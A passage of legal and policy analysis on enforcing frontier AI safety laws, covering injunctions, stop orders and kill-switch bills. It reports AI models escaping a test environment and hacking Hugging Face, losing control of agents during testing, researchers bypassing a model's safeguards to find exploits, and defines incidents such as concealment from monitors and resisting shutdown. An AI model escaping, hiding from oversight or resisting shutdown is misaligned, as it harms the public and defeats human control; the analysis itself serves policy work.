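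The definition of an incident can also keep information from the state. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law therefore makes reporting loss of control conditional on harm, although the attorney general can sue without showing harm. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

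### SB 53's enforcement record

By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 had become public. The attorney general's one major suit against a frontier developer cited other laws in its caption. The public complaints about specific releases came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies.

The first complaint, in February, concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said the model had reached the "high" threshold and that OpenAI had apparently released it without those safeguards.

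OpenAI said it was complying with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only when long-range autonomy accompanied high cybersecurity risk. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

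It is hard to say who was right because the dispute depends on how a court would read a company's own rules. In contract cases, courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it. None of the bills applies that principle to frameworks, but a drafter could add it. Without it, a developer may be able to choose the more convenient meaning at launch.

The September complaint is easier to check because it concerns documents OpenAI published. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The published reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. The Midas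 Project alleged at least three violations.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer framework explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. That answer does not explain the missing tiers. OpenAI may have assigned them internally without publishing them. If so, it might have kept its promise to assign them but still published an incomplete transparency report. The Midas Project also said the older framework has no assessment of loss of control, so the two documents are not interchangeable.

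Both complaints relied on documents that OpenAI published at release, so neither could have come much earlier. The September complaint came within about two weeks of Astra's launch but about three months after the GPT-5.6 preview. A small nonprofit can evidently check a framework against a launch report, though only the attorney general can sue over what it finds.

The attorney general's suit arose from a different event. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack, which Wiener called a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

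Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued in San Francisco. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which resembles one of SB 53's grounds, but SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine, while the older laws also let the state ask a court to order changes. On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory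 safety standards and oversight.

California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack, even though the attack had an identifiable victim and was widely publicized. The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and that it only recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026) reported the accusation of obstruction in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* and had asked OpenAI for comment. If these allegations are accurate, an attorney general cannot count on a subpoena to produce an unwilling developer's test records within two weeks.

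### Fourteen days

In the invented case, the attorney general hears about the skipped biological-weapons test 14 days before launch. The office can read the published framework the same day. If the framework set a deadline for the test and that deadline has passed, the framework and a sworn statement from the employee may be enough to file a suit by day 3. If the framework is vague, the office would probably have no case under the state laws, however convincing the employee is.

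Under SB 1047, the attorney general could also immediately demand the unredacted protocol, though the bill set no deadline for handing it over. If the protocol required the test to have been done by then, the office could sue for an injunction without alleging harm, though the court could refuse to grant it. The compute-based fine would be harder to get because the office would have to show that skipping the test was itself an imminent threat to public safety.

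Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could check the employee's story by ordering an immediate assessment by the developer's verification organization, which is entitled to timely access to records, staff and systems. The organization could find out within days whether anyone had run the test. But the bill sets no deadline for such an assessment and does not expressly include it among the reports that opted-in states receive. The organization can also refer only breaches of section 5 to attorneys general, and ignoring a framework is a breach of section 4. A drafter should extend the referral power to the whole act.

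If the employee had kept quiet, the office would probably know nothing before day 14. An outside group might notice the missing result in the transparency report a week or two after launch, too late to recall any published weights. If the developer kept the model in-house, there would be no transparency report to check.

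## Court injunctions against deployment

In the invented case, the attorney general may be ready to sue over the skipped biological-weapons test by day 3, but the office needs an injunction to delay the launch on day 14. Whether it can get one depends on what the statute lets a court order and what the judge requires the state to prove first.

### SB 1047's injunction clause

California lawmakers rewrote this clause twice in the summer of 2024. Under the July 3 text, a court could issue "orders to modify, implement a full shutdown, or delete the covered model." A full shutdown meant that the developer stopped training or running the model, or the copies and modified versions it controlled. All of these orders required past harm or an imminent risk.

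The clause that the July text replaced applied the same harm condition to injunctions and deletion, but it listed shutdown separately, among the "other relief" a court could grant as it saw fit. A judge could therefore have shut down a model that had hurt nobody, although for violations before 2026 the model had to present an imminent threat. The July text put shutdown under the harm condition too. It still let a court grant "any other relief" it thought appropriate, but a developer would have argued that a general phrase cannot override a specific limit.

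In the invented case, the state would probably have lost under the July text, because nobody has been hurt and, without the test result, the office cannot easily show that the model is an imminent risk.

The final text, in AGORA's copy, reads only "Injunctive or declaratory relief." (Declaratory relief is a ruling on what the law requires that doesn't order anyone to act.) Calvin said the change brought the conditions for an injunction closer to existing California law, where the bar is "high but reachable when truly necessary." He also noted that the bill no longer named shutdown or deletion.

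Losing those two words mattered little before a release, because an order not to launch is an ordinary injunction that a court can grant without special wording. A judge would want clear authority before ordering deletion, though, because it would destroy a model that cost $500 million in computing power. An order to shut a model down falls in between. The final bill still required every developer to build the capability for a prompt full shutdown before training began, so a developer could hardly have argued that a shutdown was technically impossible.

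### What a California judge would ask

Calvin described existing law as allowing injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, meaning harm that money cannot repair afterward. That is roughly the rule for private plaintiffs. Governments have an easier test, which the California Supreme Court set out in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a county's attempt to stop a company from accepting certain wastes at a disposal site. It applies to a preliminary injunction, the temporary order that lasts until trial, and has four steps:

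1. The judge checks whether the law specifically provides for injunctions. If it does, the legislature has already decided that violations harm the public.
2. The government must show that it will probably prove the violation at trial. If it does, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.
3. The defendant can try to show that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. If it fails, the government normally gets the injunction.
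4. If the defendant succeeds, the judge compares the actual harm to each side and considers how strong the government's case is.

SB 1047's final clause passes the first step because it names injunctive relief. At the second step, the state would rely on the duty to implement the safety protocol as written. If the protocol required the test by a date that has passed, the protocol and the employee's sworn statement might be enough. If it set no date, the developer would say it still had time to run the test before launch. The judge could then ask the developer to promise to run it by then and put that promise in an order, which would give the state most of what it wants.

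The third step is harder to predict. On the figures used earlier, a two-week delay would cost the developer $80 million, or 0.4% of its annual revenue, which does not seem grave. But the developer probably could not recover that money even if it won at trial, because California does not require the state to post a bond to cover the losses of a wrongly enjoined defendant. The developer would also argue that a lost lead over competitors is impossible to price. If the judge agreed, the case would go to the fourth step, where the state would need some evidence of actual danger. An expert could explain what the test measures and how similar models have performed on it.

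California's suit against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft illustrates the test. The attorney general and three city attorneys sued in May 2020, alleging that the companies had wrongly classified their drivers as independent contractors. A San Francisco judge granted a preliminary injunction in August, and an appeals court applying *IT Corp.* upheld it in October. The injunction never took effect, because the appeals court had suspended it while considering the case and voters approved a ballot measure in November that exempted the companies.

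Whether an appeal suspends an order in California depends partly on what the order requires. An appeal automatically suspends an order to take some action, but usually not an order to refrain from one. A developer ordered to run a safety test can therefore appeal and put off the test in the meantime, whereas an order forbidding launch until the test is complete stays in force unless a court lifts it. The attorney general should therefore ask for an order forbidding launch. It is also better to go to court before launch, because judges look at an order's effect as well as its wording, and an order to withdraw a model already on sale looks more like an order to act, which an appeal would suspend.

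### How fast a restraining order can issue

A temporary restraining order covers the days before a judge can hear a request for a preliminary injunction. In California state court, the attorney general normally has to notify the developer by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing. The judge may rule the same day, mainly on written statements. An attorney general who files on day 3 could have an order by day 4 or 5.

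The sworn evidence has to come from people who know the facts. The employee could state which test the company skipped and how they know, and someone from the attorney general's office could attach the published framework to a statement of their own. An anonymous tip would carry little weight, so if the employee will speak to the office but not sign a statement, the office may have no case. The developer could respond with a sworn statement from its head of safety that another test covered the same risk. A judge with only an hour to consider the request cannot resolve that scientific dispute, and might grant a short order simply because delaying deployment by a few days does less damage than wrongly allowing it.

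A judge can also issue a restraining order without notifying the developer, but only if sworn facts show that great or irreparable injury would occur before a hearing. A California court must then consider a preliminary injunction within 15 days, or 22 if there is good cause. In federal court, such an order lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same period, unless the defendant agrees to more.

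In the hypothetical case, even a short order could be enough to get the test done. If the test takes two weeks and the judge stops the launch on day 4, the developer can finish testing by day 18, around the time of the next hearing. Running the test might also cost the developer less than fighting over it in court.

### The state laws that dropped injunctions

New York's first RAISE Act had the same broad wording as SB 1047's final text. Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) reproduces the clause, which let the attorney general seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" for any violation of section 1421. Section 1421 contained the deployment prohibition, so the attorney general could have asked a judge to stop an unreasonably dangerous release without waiting for harm.

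New York's rewritten act has no clause authorizing injunctions. Section 1427, in the New York Legislature's current text, authorizes a civil action "to recover a civil penalty" and mentions no other remedy. Law-firm summaries disagree about whether New York still allows injunctions, probably in part because the old text is still in circulation. Counsel Stack's page, for example, has a 2026 citation but prints the replaced clause under section 1422, which now contains the incident-reporting rules. Readers can recognize the current text by its effective date of January 1, 2027.

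SB 53's penalty section also provides only for a fine.

| Text | What the clause lets the state seek | Condition on an injunction |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Injunction, including shutdown or deletion | Past harm or imminent risk |
| SB 1047, final | Injunctive or declaratory relief | None stated |
| RAISE Act, first version | Injunctive or declaratory relief | Violation of section 1421 |
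| RAISE Act, rewritten | Civil penalty | No injunction clause |
| SB 53 | Civil penalty | No injunction clause |
| FRONTIER Act, sections 4 and 5 | Civil penalty and injunction "ensuring compliance" | None stated, but a state must have opted in |

### Using general powers instead

A missing injunction clause does not end the matter, because state attorneys general have older powers that cover most kinds of business.

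California's unfair competition law bans any "unlawful" business practice, and courts let plaintiffs base a claim on a violation of almost any other law. A court may enjoin anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and the word "proposes" helps a plaintiff seeking to block a launch in advance. The attorney general could argue that a developer that breaks its framework violates SB 53, and that a court may therefore enjoin the practice as unlawful. The November 2026 suit against OpenAI already relies on the unfair competition law.

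A developer would reply that the legislature chose a fine for SB 53 and that the state cannot add a second remedy through another statute. The state would probably win this point, but nobody has tested it in a case about an AI release. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base an unfair competition claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed the right to sue under that law itself. Under SB 53, only the attorney general may sue for the penalty, but that provision does not state that the penalty is the only remedy.

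New York's equivalent is Executive Law section 63(12), under which the attorney general can ask a court to stop "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or "persistent fraud or illegality" in business. The statute requires five days' notice, which fits within the 14 days. In *People v. Greenberg* (2016), New York's highest court held that the attorney general does not have to prove irreparable harm to obtain a permanent injunction under this section.

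Skipping one test once is hard to call "repeated" or "persistent" illegality, but the statute defines persistent illegality to include continuing an illegal act, and repeated illegality to include conduct that affects more than one person. The attorney general could argue that the developer violates its framework every day the test remains undone, or that a launch to millions of users affects more than one person. A fraud claim might be simpler, because if the developer's website still promises the test, the developer is misleading everyone who relies on that page.

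A developer in New York has a better argument from legislative history against an injunction than a developer in California. New York lawmakers enacted an injunction clause and then replaced it with one that provides only for penalties, so a judge could infer that they wanted no injunctions. But section 1427 doesn't say that its penalties are exclusive, so the judge could also reason that lawmakers removed a special power to seek injunctions and left the general one alone. Lawmakers could settle the question by adding a sentence that preserves the attorney general's other remedies.

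Illinois's consumer fraud act lets the attorney general seek an injunction against someone who is "about to use" an unfair or deceptive practice. It is a weaker substitute because it covers unfairness and deception, not every violation of law. The act might cover a company that publicly promised a test and skipped it, but a company that never published a framework might not have deceived anyone.

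Under its general powers, the state can stop only conduct that is already unlawful. If a developer's framework promises only to "consider" biological risk, invoking SB 53 under those powers gives the attorney general nothing to enforce.

The FRONTIER Act would complicate this route but not fully close it. Under the U.S. House text, states could still enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, including the unfair competition law. The SB 53 duty that California wanted to borrow would probably be unenforceable, but the state might borrow the FRONTIER Act's own framework duty instead. It could argue that this imposes no "new substantive obligations" because the federal act already imposes that duty. A developer would object that Congress designed an opt-in system for state enforcement and did not expect states to bypass it. The outcome is uncertain, but the argument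 could matter to a state that cannot opt in because the federal regulations do not exist yet.

### The federal test

A federal judge would start from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to limit the Navy's use of sonar that could injure whales. The U.S. Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to succeed on the merits, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order is in the public interest. The lower court had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the Supreme Court said was too lenient.

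A requirement of likely harm is poorly suited to catastrophes, which are unlikely but very large. Suppose experts give an untested model a 2% chance of contributing to a $100 billion epidemic. The expected loss is $2 billion, 25 times the $80 million cost of a two-week delay, yet a 2% chance is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. The attorney general could argue that releasing the model is certain to expose the public to an unmeasured danger, and that this exposure is itself the harm. Some judges would accept that argument, but others would say it evades the requirement in *Winter*.

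Until recently, some federal courts applied an easier test to government agencies seeking injunctions. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the National Labor Relations Board wanted a judge to order Starbucks to reinstate fired workers in Memphis while their case was pending. The lower courts had required little more than reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. The Supreme Court rejected that approach and required the ordinary four-part test unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

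The FRONTIER Act's clauses on injunctions "ensuring compliance" don't specify the test, so *Winter* would presumably apply. But under the same bill, if someone has violated an emergency order or is about to, the court "shall issue" an injunction without any showing of irreparable harm. If Congress wants injunctions for framework violations to be as easy to get, it should repeat that language in sections 4 and 5.

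A state suing in federal court would also have to post security for an injunction, because the federal rules exempt only the United States. Judges have some discretion over the amount, but a developer losing $80 million would ask for at least that much. The bill could exempt states too.

### Could "ensuring compliance" delay a release?

If the judge finds that the state meets the standard for an injunction, whether the order blocks release depends on the wording of the developer's framework. If the developer wrote "We will not release a model until it has completed the test," an order to comply also bars release until the safety test is done. Under a framework that requires staff to finish the test by the end of training, the deadline has already passed, so strict compliance is impossible. A judge could still order the test and block release until it is done, reasoning that the public was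 supposed to have that protection before launch. The developer would object that the framework never linked the test to release, and that an injunction should burden a defendant no more than is necessary to cure the violation. A judge might compromise by ordering the test but allowing the launch to go ahead if the test ran late.

The developer might also delete the promise after the state sues, which the FRONTIER Act generally allows. The attorney general should therefore ask the judge to enforce the version that applied when the developer skipped the test.

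An injunction could do less under section 5. It could require a very large developer to give its independent verification organization access to records, or to obtain an extra assessment that the Under Secretary has required. But section 5 doesn't make a favorable assessment a condition of release, so the developer could cooperate fully and still launch on day 14.

Section 8(l) is another obstacle for the federal attorney general. It makes emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official may limit deployment on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other provision authorizes such action unless it expressly refers to section 8, and the injunction clauses don't. *Winter* requires the attorney general to show that serious harm is likely, but the more the government's case relies on an imminent catastrophe, the more it resembles the action that section 8(l) forbids.

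The attorney general could try to avoid the exclusivity rule by arguing that the suit concerns a broken promise, not an imminent danger. That might work, since the rule depends on the grounds for the action. State attorneys general are not federal officials, so the rule doesn't bind them. It would be odd if Congress meant to give states a more secure route to an injunction than the federal government has. A short exception for suits under sections 4 and 5 would fix the problem.

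### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the thresholds for casualties and damage matched California's. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

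Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who assess developers. The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public.

Under *IT Corp.*, a California judge who finds a probable violation presumes that the public interest favors an injunction, and the developer has to rebut that. Anthropic's draft would nearly reverse this by requiring the government to prove an approaching catastrophe whether or not the developer had broken its promises. In the hypothetical case, the department would have the employee's report but no test result, so it would probably lose. A developer that ran the test and found a danger would create stronger evidence against itself than one that never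 ran it.

Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, criticized the draft for telling the judge to consider the damage from blocking a model but not the damage from failing to block it. The omission may matter less than it seems, because a judge who has found an imminent catastrophic risk already knows what could happen without an order. But a judge who is unsure of that finding might take the omission as a hint to refuse one.

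Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin's more serious objection is that the draft would probably make court orders harder to get than under existing law. It would threaten unfair competition suits, at least where the state's case rested on catastrophic danger. A suit based only on a broken promise might survive, but the draft would also preempt the state framework laws that make such a promise binding.

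The draft was also narrower than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for government power to stop or discourage the release of any model posing "a significant risk of catastrophic harm." A risk can be significant without being imminent. For example, an untested model might help a novice make a pathogen, but an attack could be a year away.

Anthropic defended the draft but conceded that parts of it needed work. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a longer answer from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said the aim was to let the department, supported by an evaluator's assessment,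 ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but the bar could not be so high that nobody ever used it. He promised to revise the wording on state laws but offered only to continue the discussion on blocking models.

A test based on the aim Cimino described would be easier to meet than the draft's test, because an evaluator can often show that a model is capable and poorly protected without knowing whether anyone is about to misuse it. If Anthropic wrote that aim into the bill, much of the objection to the standard of proof would disappear.

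Cimino compared the procedure to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that those dangers are ordinary in scale, while a mistake with a frontier model may be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterward. He added that even the workplace law lets a judge issue a restraining order without notice. An emergency order fits his preference for acting first, because an official acts before any court does.

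Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act defines urgency better than the AI bills do. It covers a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm "immediately or before the imminence of such danger can be eliminated" through ordinary enforcement, so the standard depends partly on how slow ordinary enforcement is. Applied to AI, the test would be whether the chance to prevent the harm will be gone before a normal lawsuit ends. A developer about to publish model weights would plainly meet that test, even if nobody could use the model in an attack for months.

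### When an order comes too late

If the developer offers the model as a service, a court can still usefully order it to suspend access after day 14. The public will already have been exposed for some days, and the company will appeal, but the developer still controls the only copy, so suspending access cuts users off at once.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls who runs the model. An injunction binds the developer, its staff and people who knowingly act together with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the files. SB 1047's July text reflected this limit by restricting shutdown and deletion orders for modified versions to those "controlled by the developer." A judge could still make the company remove its download page and stop it from publishing an improved version. Removal within an hour might prevent some copying, and a frontier model needs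 expensive hardware to run, but a single copy on a server abroad is enough to supply everyone else.

Giving notice of a lawsuit is therefore risky in this variant. A developer that learns on day 3 of a hearing on day 4 could publish the same afternoon, since none of these laws requires it to wait until its announced launch date. The attorney general would have to ask for an order without notice and persuade the judge that the company might release early. Evidence that staff had discussed moving the date would help. A statute that froze any release between the state's filing and the first hearing would also help. The developer would call such a freeze a restraint on speech, but it might last only a day or two.

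The permanence of publication also makes the state's case easier to argue beforehand. The developer can publish on day 30 if the judge wrongly delays it, but the state cannot recover the weights if the judge wrongly refuses. This helps with irreparable harm under *Winter* and with the comparison of harms at the last step of *IT Corp.*

SB 1047 would have let a court stop staff from using a model that the developer kept in-house, because its prohibition covered internal use. Under the framework laws, a court could do this only if the developer had promised to test the model before using it internally. The attorney general would also have trouble explaining to a judge why the case is urgent, because there is no launch to prevent and staff may have been using the model for weeks.

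An injunction might force a developer to run a safety test and still leave the state unable to stop the release of a dangerous model. Suppose the judge delays the launch until the developer runs the test, and the test shows that the model is very good at helping novices make a pathogen. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could take that result back to court and ask for an order under the deployment prohibition. Under SB 53, the rewritten RAISE Act or section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have done what it promised, and the judge would have to lift the order unless the developer's framework also says that it will not release a model that fails.

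## Government stop orders and approval before release

A court enforcing a developer's framework can require only what the developer promised in it. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model because it is dangerous, even if the developer had followed its framework and broken no law. Other proposals would delay every covered release until officials had a chance to examine the model, without anyone first having to show that the particular model is dangerous.

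The FRONTIER Act may still change. Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on November 19 but had not released the bill's text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July text remains the only full version.

### What the Secretary has to find

The Secretary can issue an emergency order after finding that the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The U.S. House of Representatives text defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass casualties or enormous damage. Read literally, the definition can therefore be met even if any deaths would be far off, as long as the risk of them is near. For example, a model that could teach a novice to make a pathogen would create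 the risk on the day of its release, even if nobody could finish a weapon for a year.

A developer would object that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless, because any dangerous model already in use poses a present risk. The government could answer that Congress may define a word as it likes, and that the definition still excludes remote dangers, such as those from a model whose training has barely begun. The government has the stronger textual argument, but judges are wary of readings that make a word meaningless. A drafter who wants the broad reading should add that the harm itself need not be close in time.

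The power covers more companies than the framework duty because it applies to any company that has trained or started training a frontier model, whatever its revenue. An order can restrict only certain customers, purposes or channels of access, or apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. In the invented case, the Secretary could forbid deployment until the developer completes the biological-weapons test.

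The finding must be in writing and give its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, staff must first apply them to the model in a technical assessment. This gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish methods, since no assessment is required without them. A deadline for publishing them would remove that incentive. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary but can proceed even if the Under Secretary objects.

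If a very large developer's independent verification organization determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable, and no later than 72 hours after the determination. An organization that is still investigating therefore has no deadline. The Secretary must consider the referral but has no deadline either, and does not have to explain a decision to do nothing. Requiring the Secretary to answer in writing within a few days would fix that.

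The organization has mixed incentives. It has reason to report doubts, because it can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. But it is immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and the developer is its client.

### A dated example

The Secretary can issue a provisional order before making the full finding. This requires only a "preliminary determination" and no technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard, though the bill sets no minimum notice period. If the risk is too imminent, the Secretary can skip these steps but must explain why in writing and promptly afterward offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

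Suppose the bill is law and the employee in the invented case calls the state attorney general on February 22, 2027, two weeks before a launch planned for March 8. Section 8 gives state officials no role, so the attorney general passes the tip to the Commerce Department. The Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1.

| Date | Days after service | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 0 | The order takes effect |
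| March 4 | 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| March 8 | 7 | The planned launch date passes |
| March 11 | 10 | Last day for the developer to apply for an expedited hearing |
| April 10 | 40 | Decision due, if the developer applied on the last day |
| April 15 | 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| July 13 | 134 | A final order issued on April 14 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

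An early application can shorten the provisional order, which lapses at the 45-day limit or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. If the developer applies on March 2, the Secretary must decide by April 1, and the order would lapse by April 8.

At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase. A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary may preside.

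To issue a final order, the Secretary must make the full written finding while the provisional order is still in force. If the developer has applied for a hearing, the Secretary must also have decided the application. A Secretary who delays past April 15 loses the power to continue the suspension. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

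A developer that mainly wants to launch may do better to fix the problem than to contest the order. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the imminent risk is gone. If the developer in the example completes the test on March 15 and applies that day, the Secretary must answer by March 29. A launch on that date would be three weeks late, a delay that would cost $120 million at the earlier rate of $80 million for two weeks. If the test instead shows that the model can help novices make a pathogen, the Secretary has new facts and much better evidence for a final order.

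### Who must obey, and for which models

An emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and the companies that take over their business. It also binds anyone else who knows of the order and joins them in the prohibited activity, such as a cloud company that helps with the launch. Like an injunction, it does not bind unrelated people who have already downloaded the weights.

Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers any version of the model that someone makes by modifying the weights, including through further training, compression or merging with another model. This prevents a developer from altering the model slightly and releasing it under a new name.

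It also covers new models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Developers often train one model on another's answers, so a successor could inherit a dangerous ability without sharing any weights. This clause applies only to models developed after the order is served. If the developer had already finished such a successor by March 1, the Secretary would have to name it in the order or add it later by amendment. A partly trained successor is harder to classify, so a careful Secretary would name that too.

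In the open-weights variant of the case, these rules help mainly before publication. Afterward, they could stop the developer from releasing an improved version, but the modified-model rule does not extend the order to people unconnected to the developer. The power to issue an order without notice is therefore most useful against a planned release of weights, because a company that was warned could publish them first.

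Section 8 gives the government more power over a model kept in-house than any of the framework laws do. The Secretary could stop staff from using the model, or stop the company from training it further, even if the developer never promised to test it. However, the Secretary would have difficulty finding out that the risk exists.

### What courts cannot do, and what they must do

No court can review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse, the developer may never get a ruling on whether the facts justified it. A mistaken order could therefore delay the developer in the example by 45 days and cost it about $257 million, at the same rate, without any judge reviewing the evidence.

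The developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. Suing does not automatically suspend the order, and the judge can lift it only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion," or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, which is the usual one for agency decisions, the judge reviews whether the Secretary considered the evidence and reached a conclusion that it can support. A judge who would have decided differently may therefore still have to uphold the order.

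Section 8(m) lets the government go to court when a developer ignores an order. The federal attorney general must show that someone has violated the order or is "about to violate" it. The court then "shall issue" an injunction, restraining order or other order requiring compliance. The attorney general does not have to prove irreparable harm.

In the example, evidence that engineers had scheduled an upload for March 8 despite the order might be enough for a court order. The judge would not consider how dangerous the model is, the question that makes an ordinary federal injunction so hard to get under *Winter*. The Secretary's order is already binding, and defying it carries daily fines and, if willful, possible imprisonment. A court order still matters because disobeying it is contempt and the judge can enforce it quickly.

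"Shall" does not always remove a judge's discretion. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), a wartime price-control law provided that an injunction or other order "shall be granted" against violators. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge could still refuse an injunction against a department store that had broken the rules by mistake and corrected its errors, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to displace the courts' traditional discretion. Section 8(m) is clearer than that law. It expressly removes the need to prove irreparable harm, and it requires any alternative order to compel compliance too. A judge might adjust the terms of an order but would have little basis for refusing one.

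### The only federal route

The exclusivity rule in section 8(l), which complicates federal suits for an injunction, binds even the President. It covers any federal action outside section 8 that has the purpose or effect of restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer restricted on that ground outside section 8 can go straight to the Washington court, so it would get before a judge sooner than if the Secretary had followed section 8.

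The Commerce Department has already caused a shutdown under existing export control law. In June 2026, it placed controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

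Section 8(l) would have made the controls unenforceable if the department acted in substantial part because it feared an imminent catastrophic cyberattack, but would not have applied if its concern was that foreign rivals would gain useful technology. Future officials would therefore have an incentive to record foreign competition as their reason, and a court would have to decide how far to investigate whether that was the real one.

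### Two other proposals for stopping a model

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, has a much narrower trigger. Under the bill's text, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a covered incident "has occurred" outside structured testing before a system can be slowed or shut down (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). The announcement describes the power more broadly, as applying to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm" (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

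Four kinds of event qualify:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

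Only the second requires harm, so the bill would let the government stop a system that had disobeyed its operators even if no one had been hurt. A test's prediction would not be grounds for stopping one. The bill mentions "credible risk" of an incident only among the factors the Secretary must consider when writing rules for the shutdown equipment companies have to maintain.

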